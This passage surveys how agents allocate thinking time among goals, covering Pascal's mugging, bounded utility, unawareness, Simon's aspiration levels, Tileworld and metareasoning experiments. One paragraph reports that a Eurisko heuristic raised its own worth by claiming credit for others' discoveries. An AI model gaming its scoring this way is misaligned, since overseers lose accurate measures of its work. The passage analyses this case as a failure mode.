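*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows that a mere promise of a finite payoff can create such a goal. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, and Pascal, whose utility function has no upper bound, hands over the wallet.

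Giving less belief to larger promises removes the problem only if the probability falls at least as fast as the payoff grows. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that Bostrom's Pascal similarly doubts larger promises earlier in the story, when he considers a return of 20,000 livres much less likely than one of 100. In the invention example, however, the probability only halves each minute, while the payoff quadruples.

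*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, for one broad class of agents, probabilities cannot fall fast enough to keep expected utility finite. Such an agent gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce, with a computable lower limit on each probability. If its utility depends on what it perceives, is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The proof uses programs that come early in the list of all programs but have enormous outputs. The largest output among the first *n* programs exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, so the payoffs repeatedly grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Experience doesn't help, because de Blanc constructs these environments to match everything the agent has seen so far.

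*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) similarly finds that a computable utility function has well-defined expected values in such a setting if and only if it is bounded. De Blanc mentions other remedies, such as considering fewer environments, but suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of handling goals without an upper bound has a drawback. Someone about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten while multiplying the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. A theory is *reckless* if it implies that the whole series is worth accepting, since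 it then implies that any sure thing is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something big enough. A theory is *timid* if it implies that some trade of this kind should be rejected, however large the gain. The only other possibility is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

For an agent that maximises expected value, being reckless is the same as having no upper bound on value. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with very plausible principles. The woman's invention illustrates this. Before she starts, its expected value is infinite, but any payoff she finds will be finite. She would therefore give up whatever she found for the chance to start again, and she knows this in advance.

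Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He acknowledges that choosing the research seems absurd, but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism but doesn't show that the view is right.

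### Limiting utility or ignoring small chances

A bound on utility works in the invention example if it is low enough. If the invention can be worth at most 1,024 and she has found nothing so far, the expected gain reaches 32 in the fifth minute and then halves every minute, so the invention never takes time from a goal that gains 1,000. Perfect information is worth at most 94, and after rescaling, the limit on thinking applies again. But if the bound is about 1.1 trillion, the expected gain stays above 1,000 from the tenth minute to the thirtieth. She then spends 21 minutes in a row on the invention for the same chance of under 0.2%.

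A bound also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. If acting in minute *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, never acting is worth nothing, and there is no penalty for waiting, she can always do better by waiting another minute. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which further delay is always better, and requires utility to be continuous as well as bounded. Roughly, this means that the value of acting later and later must approach the value of never acting.

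She also has to decide what the bound applies to. If it applies to her total utility, great success with the flats and the chess could make planning the allotment almost worthless, although nothing about the beans has changed. Beckstead and Thomas object that timid theories make choices depend on things the agent cannot affect, even events in distant galaxies. A bound on the total also means that her total utility is no longer the sum of the utilities of separate goals, so she can't divide her thinking time by planning for each goal on its own. If she bounds each goal's utility separately, the total is still a sum, but an endless list of goals can have unlimited total worth unless the bounds shrink towards zero.

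The objections raised by Wilkinson and by Beckstead and Thomas also apply to *probability discounting*, which ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the woman would ignore the invention from the tenth minute on. But if she judged all the remaining minutes as one block, their combined chance would be nearly 1 in 512, which is above the threshold, so the answer depends on how she divides up her thinking. The rule can also stop her doing ordinary work. If exactly one of 5,000 lines of play solves a chess problem, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance, so she would never check the first one, even though checking them all would be certain to succeed.

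Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, *tail discounting*, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of a whole plan's possible outcomes, except to break ties. Under this rule, the chess search counts if she judges it as a single plan. The threshold still produces strange results, because a chance just below it of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

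A budget of minutes can limit the time she spends on the invention without changing how she values anything. If she allows speculative goals six minutes in every hour, her other goals keep the remaining 54. She is then no longer maximising expected utility, and if the invention does work, she will take ten times longer to find out than if she worked on it full time. The budget has to cover all speculative goals together, because ten of them with six minutes each would use up the hour.

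## Goals not yet thought of and goals that thinking changes

A budget of minutes for speculative goals covers only goals that the woman has already thought of, so in March it would have included no time for Portuguese. If she does not know how often she will think of new goals or what they tend to be worth, she cannot work out the opportunity cost of her thinking time.

Let $K$ be the uses of ten minutes that she can list, $G$ all the uses she could make of them, and $v_g$ the gain from use $g$, leaving out the use she is considering. She can calculate only the left-hand side of

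$$\max_{g \in K} v_g \;\le\; \max_{g \in G} v_g.$$

Suppose ten minutes of thinking would gain 6 if she spent them on the flats, 4 on the chess, and 30 on planning a request for a transfer to Lisbon, which has never occurred to her. Based on the goals she has listed, the opportunity cost of thinking about the flats is 4. That figure will jump when she thinks of the transfer, although nothing else will have changed. Someone who knew her situation better might put it at 30, but she has no probability for the transfer, so for her 30 is not an expected utility. If her estimates for the listed goals are right, her only possible error is to spend too long on them, and she cannot tell how much too long.

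### Unawareness and low probability

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her present decision without gathering evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore includes both the early industrialists' ignorance of a global greenhouse effect and ordinary lapses, such as forgetting that interest rates can rise.

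Giving a possibility a low probability is different from never having thought of it. If the woman thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the landlord will sell the building, and a sale would lose her 500, the possibility subtracts 0.5 from the expected value of renting there. If a sale has never occurred to her, it subtracts nothing, and the probabilities of the possibilities she has listed already add up to 1. Ordinary Bayesian learning, or *conditionalisation*, moves probability among the listed possibilities when evidence comes in, but it cannot add a new possibility to the list.

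Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for that step. If $P$ gives the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and $P^+$ gives them afterwards, then for any two incompatible possibilities $A$ and $B$ that it already had in mind and thought possible,

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}.$$

Suppose the woman expects her opponent to capture her bishop with probability ⅔ or castle with probability ⅓, and has thought of no other moves. She then notices that he could sacrifice a rook, and gives that move a probability of ¼, which the rule does not supply. The rule then lowers the probability of the capture to ½ and of castling to ¼. If she prepares for the most likely move first, as Horvitz's theorem recommends, the capture still comes before castling, and she only has to decide where the sacrifice goes in the order.

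Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule does not hold in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship than it did before, and this change in the ratio is not irrational.

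A defender could say that you first added the party to your list with the old ratios intact, and then learned something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that no separate piece of evidence prompts the second step. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides the process differently. The agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set. He argues that similar counterexamples by Anna Mahtani show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can define a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

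Steele and Stefánsson still accept the rule when the new possibility does not affect how the old ones compare. Discovering Portuguese does not affect whether the opponent will castle. But the thought that the landlord might sell could change how she rates both flats and how much she wants an allotment nearby. She would then have to re-estimate several marginal returns, and Steele and Stefánsson find no general rule for which of her old beliefs she can keep.

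### A value for "something I have not thought of"

Horvitz's "unknown" category had a probability and an expected solving time. To compare it with the flats or the chess, the woman would also have to give it a utility.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) shows how an agent's choices can reveal the utility she assigns to a result she can't yet describe. In its example, a patient chooses between an old drug and a new one. Each may succeed, fail, or have some result that nobody can yet describe, labelled $x$ for "none of the above". With two drugs and three possible results for each, there are nine possible states, of which the patient can fully describe four. Her preferences determine a probability for every state and a utility for $x$ if they satisfy seven axioms.

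With invented figures, suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails, and the new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2, and leads to $x$ with probability 0.1. The new drug is better if

$$0.7 + 0.1\,u(x) > 0.6, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad u(x) > -1.$$

A patient who sets $u(x)$ to 0 should take the new drug, and one who sets it to −3 should stay on the old one.

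Karni and Vierø interpret $u(x)$ as the patient's fear of the unknown or her excitement about it. The axioms do not show whether that attitude is sensible. Karni and Vierø also leave the anticipation of new *actions* to future work. The woman's problem involves new actions, since a goal she has not thought of is largely a new use for her time.

It is also unclear what the catch-all category contains. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson reject an *objective* catch-all, meaning every way the world might be that the agent has left out. To understand it, she would need access to a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she knows, and she has no such access. They accept a *subjective* catch-all, which stands for whatever she suspects she has missed. This is vague, but people use equally vague categories without trouble, such as "some unusual road incident" when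 they decide whether to cycle to work.

They think past surprises can help to set the catch-all's value. In their example, a policymaker might favour cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere under every outcome she can list, and still reject the idea because major technologies have had harmful unforeseen effects before. If the listed outcomes have a total probability of 0.9 and an average advantage of 2, rejecting it implies that she values the catch-all, which has a probability of 0.1, at less than −18. Someone can then ask her whether the history of technology supports a figure that low.

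The woman could consult her diary in the same way. Suppose that 50 hours of walks with no set subject gave her five new goals, four worth 5 each and one worth 200. They average 4.4 an hour, compared with 2 for an hour of chess. Without the one large find, the average is 0.4. Her diary is therefore much better evidence of how often new goals turn up than of what they are worth, and it leaves out every goal she failed to find. She can make the diary a little more useful by noting when the surprises came. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should expect more surprises in new or complex situations, so she has more reason to keep an hour free after moving to another town than in her tenth year on the same street.

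The 200 is also doubtful because she gave Portuguese that value after a year of learning it, and before she started she might have given it almost nothing.

### Thinking that changes what the agent wants

Some goals that thinking produces cause no difficulty. While comparing the flats, the woman decides to look up bus times. She wants them only to help her choose a flat, so their value is already part of the value of that choice. Her only risk is counting it twice. If a good choice is worth 6 and she counts 6 for the choice and another 6 for the bus times, she will give the flats time that should go to the chess.

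Thinking can also change what she wants for its own sake. Suppose an evening spent reflecting on her Sundays has an even chance of changing her preference from chess to Portuguese. She now values a year of chess at 10 and a year of Portuguese at 2, and has time for only one. If her preference changes, she will value chess at 3 and Portuguese at 12, and give up chess.

The evening has an expected value of ½ × (2 − 10) = −4 using her present utilities, before she subtracts anything for the time. Using the utilities she will have afterwards, it is worth ½ × (12 − 3) = +4.5. The formula for the value of computation (VOC) uses one utility function throughout and doesn't specify which to use here.

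If she always uses her earlier utilities, she will avoid any thought that might change her mind about what matters. She would give up as much as 4 to prevent the evening's reflection. This policy protects her from manipulation, but it also keeps her from reconsidering goals she holds only because she has never examined them.

Scoring by later utilities makes the opposite mistake. Suppose a different train of thought had an even chance of making her so fond of counting cars from her window that she would value doing so 1,000 more than anything else. That train of thought would score +500 and take priority over everything on her list. Her later utilities also may not be in the same unit as her earlier ones.

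She could require a thought to be worth having under both her current and her later utilities. This rules out the cars, but also the evening's reflection and any other thought that leads her to give up something she now values. Or she could average the two scores, if she could find a common unit. The reflection is then worth having if her later utilities get more than 47% of the weight, but she has no obvious way to choose between 45% and 50%.

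Steele and Stefánsson propose that if you expect only to become more aware between now and some later time, you should not expect your preference between two actions to be different then. If the woman expects to prefer Portuguese once she has thought of something she is now missing, she should prefer it already. Otherwise she would be willing to pay to stop her better-informed self from choosing, which seems irrational.

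The principle excludes changes in fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a parent who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, because he expects to forget them and want another child. It may be reasonable for him to bind his later self, since he is better informed now than he will be then. To apply the principle, the woman would therefore have to know whether her evening of thinking will give her information or change her fundamental values, and she may not be able to tell beforehand. The principle seems right where it applies, but there is still no agreed way to score thinking that changes an agent's fundamental values.

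### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat built two programs, AM and Eurisko, that created their own tasks and decided which to work on next. AM, which appeared in 1976, looked for new concepts in mathematics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, write that AM was limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the new fields it opened up. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had seemed to promise superintelligent machines, but observes that no automated mathematicians followed.

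Its successor, Eurisko, could work on its own heuristics as well as on mathematics, naval fleets and microchips. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes three nested choices. The program picks a broad topic, such as number theory, and works on it for minutes to, in rare cases, days of processor time. It then picks a task from an agenda within that topic, and a heuristic to apply to the task. If a task fails, the program usually puts it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might enable it to succeed next time.

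Lenat gave each topic its own agenda because discoveries in a field tend to come in bursts, with slow periods between them. A program that left a topic whenever progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries in many fields. The myopic policy makes the same mistake with the allotment, and Eurisko avoids it by staying on a topic for a while.

Every task has a rating based on the reasons for doing it. Before starting the top task, the program checks its reasons again and lowers the rating if they are out of date. If another task now has a higher rating, the program checks that one, and so on. It never rechecks the tasks further down, because Lenat assumed that ratings almost never rise while a task waits. This saves time, but it would fail for the allotment. Planning the allotment becomes more urgent as April passes, but the program could miss the change and leave the task near the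 bottom of the agenda indefinitely.

Each concept and heuristic also has a worth from 0 to 1,000. When several heuristics could apply to a task and nothing else separates them, Eurisko chooses the one with the higher worth, so heuristics with a higher worth get more processor time. Eurisko keeps two such numbers for a concept like the energy gun, a weapon in the war game Traveller. One is the gun's value to a ship, which fell from 500 to 100 after ships that relied on it lost many simulated battles. The other is the concept's usefulness to the program, which fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to find analogies with other weapons produced little.

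The fleets that came out of these simulations won the national Traveller tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat points out that nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament. But he had entered 146 concepts for the game by hand, and the journalist George Johnson reports that Eurisko found its design principles with some help from Lenat.

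Johnson also describes a heuristic whose worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. It looked for new concepts with high worth and entered its own name as their creator. Eurisko gave credit to the creators of valuable concepts, so the heuristic gained worth from other heuristics' discoveries.

This single case doesn't show how often such things happen, but it does show how a self-scoring system can go wrong without any intention to cheat. Eurisko generated many variants of its heuristics and favoured those with high scores, and writing a name in a record takes far less computing than making a discovery. The energy gun's score was more reliable because it depended on simulated battles, whose results a heuristic could not change just by claiming credit. Keeping credit records where no heuristic can write to them would prevent this particular failure, but a program would still need a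 separate test of whether the credited discoveries were any good.

Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its agendas. He reports that its changes "always resulted in bugs", and blames its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Scores based on past success have a further limit. Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*, and hindsight may be of little use for a kind of goal that the program has never pursued.

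### Needs, good enough and interruptions

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described how an agent can divide its attention among goals without adding up or comparing their worth. He gave the agent an *aspiration level*, a standard that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. When an outcome has several aspects with no common measure, such as the salary and climate that come with a job, the agent can require each to be satisfactory.

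A year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon applied the idea to an organism that wanders in search of food. Suppose it sees 1,000 new places with each move, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing food. The chance of seeing none in a hundred moves is about 1 in 22,000, so an organism that can go that long without sighting food will almost never starve. If it also needs water, it can satisfy one need and then the other, without working out how much water a meal is worth, provided that its stores last through both searches.

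*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) extends this to a mind that can attend to only one thing, or very few, at a time. Such a mind takes its goals in turn. It leaves a goal when it has achieved it, done well enough, run out of time for it, or tried every method it knows without success. Urgent needs such as hunger and sudden events such as a loud noise can interrupt it, and Simon linked emotion to these interruptions.

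Suppose the woman in the earlier table will be satisfied with a gain of 16 on the flats, 15 on the chess and 15 on the allotment. Taking them in that order, she spends two minutes on the flats, two on the chess and three on the allotment. After seven minutes she has gained 46, the most that any division of that time could achieve, without comparing marginal returns. She doesn't need to know the opportunity cost of her time either, so a goal she has never thought of doesn't affect her calculation. When she thinks of Portuguese, she can set a standard for it and add it to the queue.

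However, she did so well only because the standards happened to suit the time available. If she had insisted on 19 for the flats, she would have spent three minutes on them, two on the chess and the last two on the allotment. The time on the allotment would have gained nothing, and her total would have been 34. Somebody has to set the aspiration levels, and setting them well seems to require comparing the goals, which the levels were supposed to make unnecessary. It could also start the regress of deciding how to decide.

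Simon's reply was that experience can adjust the levels. An agent that easily finds satisfactory options raises its standard, and one that keeps failing lowers it. This takes no knowledge of the distribution of options, but the size of the adjustments matters. If the agent raises its level by $a$ after each success and lowers it by $b$ after each failure, and the worth of options is uniform between 0 and 1, the level settles around the $z$ at which rises and falls balance:

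$$a(1-z) = bz, \quad\text{so}\quad z = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

When the woman was looking for one project for the year and each search reduced her gain by 0.02, the best level was 0.8. With equal adjustments, her level would settle around 0.5, and she would gain about 0.71 on average instead of 0.80. If each search reduced her gain by 0.2, she would gain about 0.35 out of a possible 0.37. If each reduced it by only 0.001, she would gain about 0.75 instead of 0.96, because she would keep accepting mediocre projects when searching for better ones would barely reduce her gain.

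Something still has to set the adjustments, but an agent need not choose them afresh each time. Evolution can set how hungry an animal gets before it looks for food, and a designer can set similar thresholds for a program. This reply works best for needs like food and water, where bad levels soon have obvious consequences, and is weaker for goals like the allotment. If the woman never gets round to planning it and lowers her standard each spring, she will eventually be satisfied with bare soil, and the allotment will no longer count as neglected.

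## Experiments with simulated agents

Simon's aspiration levels, the myopic policy and the greedy schemes are all shortcuts. Simulations can measure how much an agent loses by using them, which argument alone cannot do. The tornado program and the planner with expiring plans worked from correct probabilities, but a simulated agent can also be made to estimate the value of a computation while its world changes. A researcher still decides which goals the simulated world contains, how often they appear and how much each is worth.

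### Goals that vanish while the agent thinks

In 1988 Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed that an agent with limited time should use its plans to restrict what it thinks about. Once the agent adopts a plan, a *filter* discards new options that are incompatible with the plan, without weighing their merits. An *override* lets an incompatible option through if it passes a quick test, and the agent then deliberates whether to change its plan. If the woman has set aside the hour for the flats, she ignores an email about the chess, but not a call saying that the allotment shed is on fire.

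Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world to test such strategies. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably. Each hole is a separate goal, so the robot must divide its time among them. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world, for example to run the same robot in a slow world and a fast one. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to control thought to depend largely on the environment. Their first experiments evaluated a version of the filter.

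Suppose the robot is heading for a hole worth 50 points, and its override requires an improvement of at least 20. It ignores a new hole worth 60 and stops to consider one worth 80. This filter usually saves time, but the robot misses an easy gain if the hole worth 60 is right beside it and the one it is heading for is far away.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment. A *bold* agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, and a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They scored each agent by the share of available points it earned, and varied the speed of the world and the planning time. Bold agents did better in slow worlds, where cautious ones kept stopping to confirm plans that were still good. In fast worlds, a cautious agent could do better because it noticed when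 the hole it was heading for had disappeared, but only if planning was quick enough. The Tileworld's designers later repeated and extended these experiments in an improved version of the Tileworld, and again found that the environment strongly affects how useful filtering is.

A small calculation with invented figures shows why both speeds matter. Suppose every hole is ten steps away, a new one is always available, and a hole has a fixed chance of vanishing in each unit of time. A step takes one unit. The bold robot always walks the full ten steps. The cautious robot checks after every step whether the hole is still there, and starts on another if it has gone. These are the average numbers of holes filled in 1,000 units of time:

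| Robot | 1% chance of vanishing | 10% chance of vanishing |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 35 |
| Cautious, each check takes 0.2 units | 78 | 39 |
| Cautious, each check takes 0.5 units | 61 | 25 |
| Notices at once, without checking | 95 | 54 |

With quick checks, which robot does better depends on how fast the world changes. With slow checks, the bold robot does better in both worlds, even though nearly two thirds of its walks in the fast one end at an empty space. The last row has the best results in both worlds, and it is close to what a good override provides. A robot that carries on until a signal that takes little time to check shows that its hole has gone gets most of the benefit of caution while spending almost no time on it.

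### Working out whether to reconsider

Ideally, an agent would reconsider its plan only when the improvement was worth more than the time spent, but it cannot know this beforehand. Schut and Wooldridge's agents instead estimate the expected values of deliberating and acting at every moment, as Russell and Wefald proposed for search. They do whichever is worth more, so their boldness is not fixed in advance.

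Suppose reconsidering takes time worth 1 and might reveal a plan worth 20 more than the present one. The value of computation (VOC) of reconsidering is positive if the chance of finding such a plan is 10%, but negative if it is 2%. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs a reasonable estimate of how fast its world is changing, and it must spend some time making the comparison at every step.

Instead of making these estimates, a committed agent assumes that the VOC of reconsidering is negative until something triggers the override. This assumption takes no time to apply, and it is usually right if plans are short compared with how long goals last. The agent does worse because of it when plans are long, when goals vanish without any sign, or when a better opportunity is hard to recognize. The override can react only to signs that someone anticipated. For example, the burning shed would have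 passed the woman's test for emergencies, but the first idle thought of learning Portuguese probably would not have.

### The metareasoning gap

Christopher Lin and his colleagues tested a more elaborate estimate of the value of computation in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. Their agent crosses a windy 100 × 100 grid to reach a goal. At each step it either makes the move its current policy recommends or stays idle while it improves the policy. Both options carry a penalty, and the agent tries to keep the total low.

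Lin and colleagues define the *metareasoning gap* as the expected cost of following the agent's crude starting policy, divided by the expected cost under the best mixture of thinking and acting. A gap of 1 means that thinking cannot help. Nobody could calculate the best mixture for these grids, so they instead used the expected cost for an agent that has the best policy from the start. An agent that has to think cannot achieve a lower expected cost than this, so the resulting ratio is an upper limit on the gap.

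The agent's planning algorithm keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action and lowers these limits as it runs. To estimate the value of another round of thinking, the agent assumes that each limit will fall by no more than it fell last time. In one version of the method, it also assumes that all the limits will fall by the same fraction of their previous drops, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely.

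For example, suppose action A has a limit of 50, which fell by 2 in the last round, and action B has a limit of 52, which fell by 10. If the next fraction is $\rho$, the limits will be $50 - 2\rho$ and $52 - 10\rho$. B overtakes A when $\rho$ is above ¼, and the expected saving from being able to switch is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} (8\rho - 2)\,d\rho = 2.25.$$

The agent should think for another round if the time it takes is worth less than 2.25. This calculation covers only the next round, but in practice the agent repeats it at every step.

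Lin and colleagues tested five conditions. In the first two, wind moved the agent only when it was acting, and the researchers varied the penalty for either thinking or acting. In the third, the penalty for anything the agent did in its starting cell was about ten times as high as elsewhere. In the last two, wind also moved the agent while it was thinking.

| Condition | Starting policy's cost | Best policy's cost | Upper limit on the gap |
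|---|---|---|---|
| Varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Varying cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Expensive start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Drifting while thinking | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Drifting, with an easier way back | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

The rival rules were to think for a fixed number of rounds and then act, to think with a fixed probability at each step, or to think only when the agent had no record of how its limits had been falling. In the first two conditions, the metareasoning agent beat all of them at every setting, even when the rivals used the best possible number of rounds or probability. It also did well when it started in a cell where thinking carried a high penalty, and it soon moved to a cell with a lower one. A second version of the method, which treated the falls in the limits as independent, did less well, probably because the limits tend to fall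 together.

When the agent drifted while thinking, the method gained little. Most of the winds led away from the goal, and thinking for one to three rounds at the start was nearly optimal. The metareasoning agent often did well, but sometimes the wind took it to a cell it had never been in. It had no record of how the limits had fallen there, so it had to think for another round, and the wind then carried it to another unfamiliar cell. An agent more willing to act on a mediocre policy would have escaped.

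The method did much better with the easier way back, even though the limit on the gap was lower there. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gap at the starting cell is an imperfect guide, because the gap at other cells had gone up. An agent that measures the gap only before setting out could badly misjudge how useful thinking will be later.

They also tried predicting several rounds of thinking ahead, which should have corrected the myopic assumption, but the prediction errors accumulated and the agent performed poorly. Callaway and colleagues' program gained from looking further ahead, but it had a correct model of its own computations. An agent with rough estimates may be right to look only one step ahead.

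### A waiter with too many tables

The grid has only one goal. Mohseni-Kabir, Veloso and Likhachev (2020), in *Efficient Robot Planning for Achieving Multiple Independent Partially Observable Tasks That Evolve*, simulated a robot waiter serving 2 to 12 tables. Each table goes through eight requests, such as food and then the bill. Customers become less satisfied as they wait, and the robot has to infer how satisfied they are. The tables do not affect one another, so they are compatible goals that share one waiter. Unlike the goals in the Gittins theorem, they change while they are waiting.

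Planning for all the tables together soon takes too long as their number grows. With a horizon of up to four steps, though, the robot can serve at most two tables, so it could plan for each pair separately and take the first action of the best plan without losing anything over those steps. Twelve tables make 66 pairs, and the method avoids planning for most of the pairs that have no chance of giving the best plan.

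Let $V_p$ be the most the robot can expect from table *p* if it attends to nothing else, and $W_p$ what it can expect if it leaves the table waiting. By serving only the best single table, the robot can be sure of an expected total of

$$L = \max_p \Bigl( V_p + \sum_{q \ne p} W_q \Bigr).$$

A group of tables *S* cannot be worth more than it would be if the robot could serve all of them at once, which is

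$$\sum_{p \in S} V_p + \sum_{q \notin S} W_q.$$

If this is below *L*, the robot can rule out the group without planning for it. (The actual method uses a somewhat tighter limit, since only one table can get the first action.) Suppose tables A, B and C have values of 5, 3 and 0 if served alone, and −6, −2 and −1 if left waiting. Serving only A gives 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The pair B and C can give at most 3 + 0 − 6 = −3, which is lower, so the robot plans only for the two pairs that include A. It still has to consider each table briefly, but it plans in detail for very few combinations.

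Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues ran 30 episodes of 20 actions in each setting. With more than six tables, planning for all of them jointly was not feasible for a full set of episodes. Where they could compare the two, the pair method was much faster and earned exactly the same reward in almost every episode. The rare differences came from ties between equally good actions.

The pair method's advantage over cruder methods is less clear. One of these planned for randomly chosen pairs of tables, with every table in at least one pair. With eight tables and a horizon of three steps, the pair method earned more than the random pairs in 27% of episodes, less in 23%, and the same in 50%. The pair method is optimal only over its short horizon, and the best three-step plan may not be the start of the best twenty-step plan. A greedy method, which assumed that after its first action it could serve every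 table in parallel, sometimes walked to one table and then straight on to another without serving the first.

The results also depend on how the designers set the rewards. Serving an unhappy table earns more than serving a contented one, and the penalty for keeping unhappy customers waiting grows with time, so the longer a table is neglected, the more the robot gains by serving it. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues say they chose the rewards to produce sensible and interesting behaviour, in which the robot switches among several tables. If the penalty for walking between tables were large enough, the robot would stay at one table, however unhappy the customers at the others became. The rewards also leave out the time the robot spends planning, so the penalty for keeping customers waiting does not grow while it plans.

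### Learning how long to think

In *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays versions of Pac-Man, Snake and Tetris that keep advancing at a fixed rate while it plans. A search program looks for good moves and finds better ones if it has more time. Before each search, a small neural network called a *gate* decides whether the search should last one, two, three or four frames of the game. Until the search finishes, the agent plays quick moves that need no search.

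The gate learns from the scores its choices lead to, so nobody has to set a penalty for thinking time. If a ghost catches Pac-Man during a long search, the lost points are the penalty. The gate takes far less time to run than the search, so it stops the regress of deciding how to decide, much as a fixed formula would. Unlike a formula, it has to be trained first.

Muppidi and colleagues compared the gate with fixed search lengths over 100 episodes. The gate outscored the best fixed length in all three games, by 2,370 to 2,149 in Pac-Man, 16.54 to 14.91 in Snake, and 45.6 to 27.6 in Tetris. The search ran at the same rate per frame whatever its length, so the gains came from better timing, not extra computing.

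When the stakes were high, the gate chose longer searches in Tetris but shorter ones in Pac-Man, as the VOC formula would predict. In Tetris, it reacted quickly on nearly empty boards and searched for longer on crowded ones, where a badly placed piece does more harm. In Pac-Man, it searched for longest when the ghosts were far away. A nearby ghost makes the next move more important but also makes delay more dangerous, and the danger of delay evidently mattered more.

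The agent also played two board games, Hex and Go, with limited thinking time for the whole game. The gate's expected score was 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go, while the best other rules scored 0.46 and 0.51. The gate mostly chose the shortest searches when little time was left, and spread its choices more widely when it had more. For Pac-Man, Snake and Tetris, the researchers then ran the game and the search on separate processors in real time, without retraining the gate. The scores stayed close to those in simulation, so the gains are less likely to have depended on a simplified model of delay. The search still had a perfect simulator of each game, which an agent outside a game would rarely have.

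In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained an agent to choose between a quick reaction and a short, medium or long plan. The reaction comes from four neural networks trained to imitate good plans on only half of the tasks. Disagreement or uncertainty in these networks suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. The agent bases its choice on this uncertainty, its distance from the goal, its previous choice, and a short history of all three.

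Each action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit for every step planned, so making and carrying out a ten-step plan takes 15 units. The table gives the average total time per task, including planning, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | Learned choice | Best fixed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) |
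| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) |
| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) |
| Steering through open space | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) |

The best fixed choice varied by task. Short plans were the best fixed choice for steering but took 306.1 units on the box-pushing task, where one wrong push can make the task impossible. The learned choice did best on all five tasks. A rule that always planned when uncertainty rose above some threshold would be a stronger baseline than these fixed choices, which ignore the agent's situation.

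Without the uncertainty score, the average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8, and without the history it rose to 43.5. But some of the information was unhelpful, since the agent moved boxes faster when it did not know its distance from the goal. When Labiosa and Hanna penalized planning more heavily, the agent planned less often, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans hardly changed. The agent had learned when to plan better than it had learned how long its plans should be.

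In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the agent improved its quick reactions by imitating the plans it had made. It planned less and less, and eventually only reacted. Thinking about a kind of problem can therefore become less valuable once the agent has thought about similar ones, a change that a fixed performance profile would not capture.

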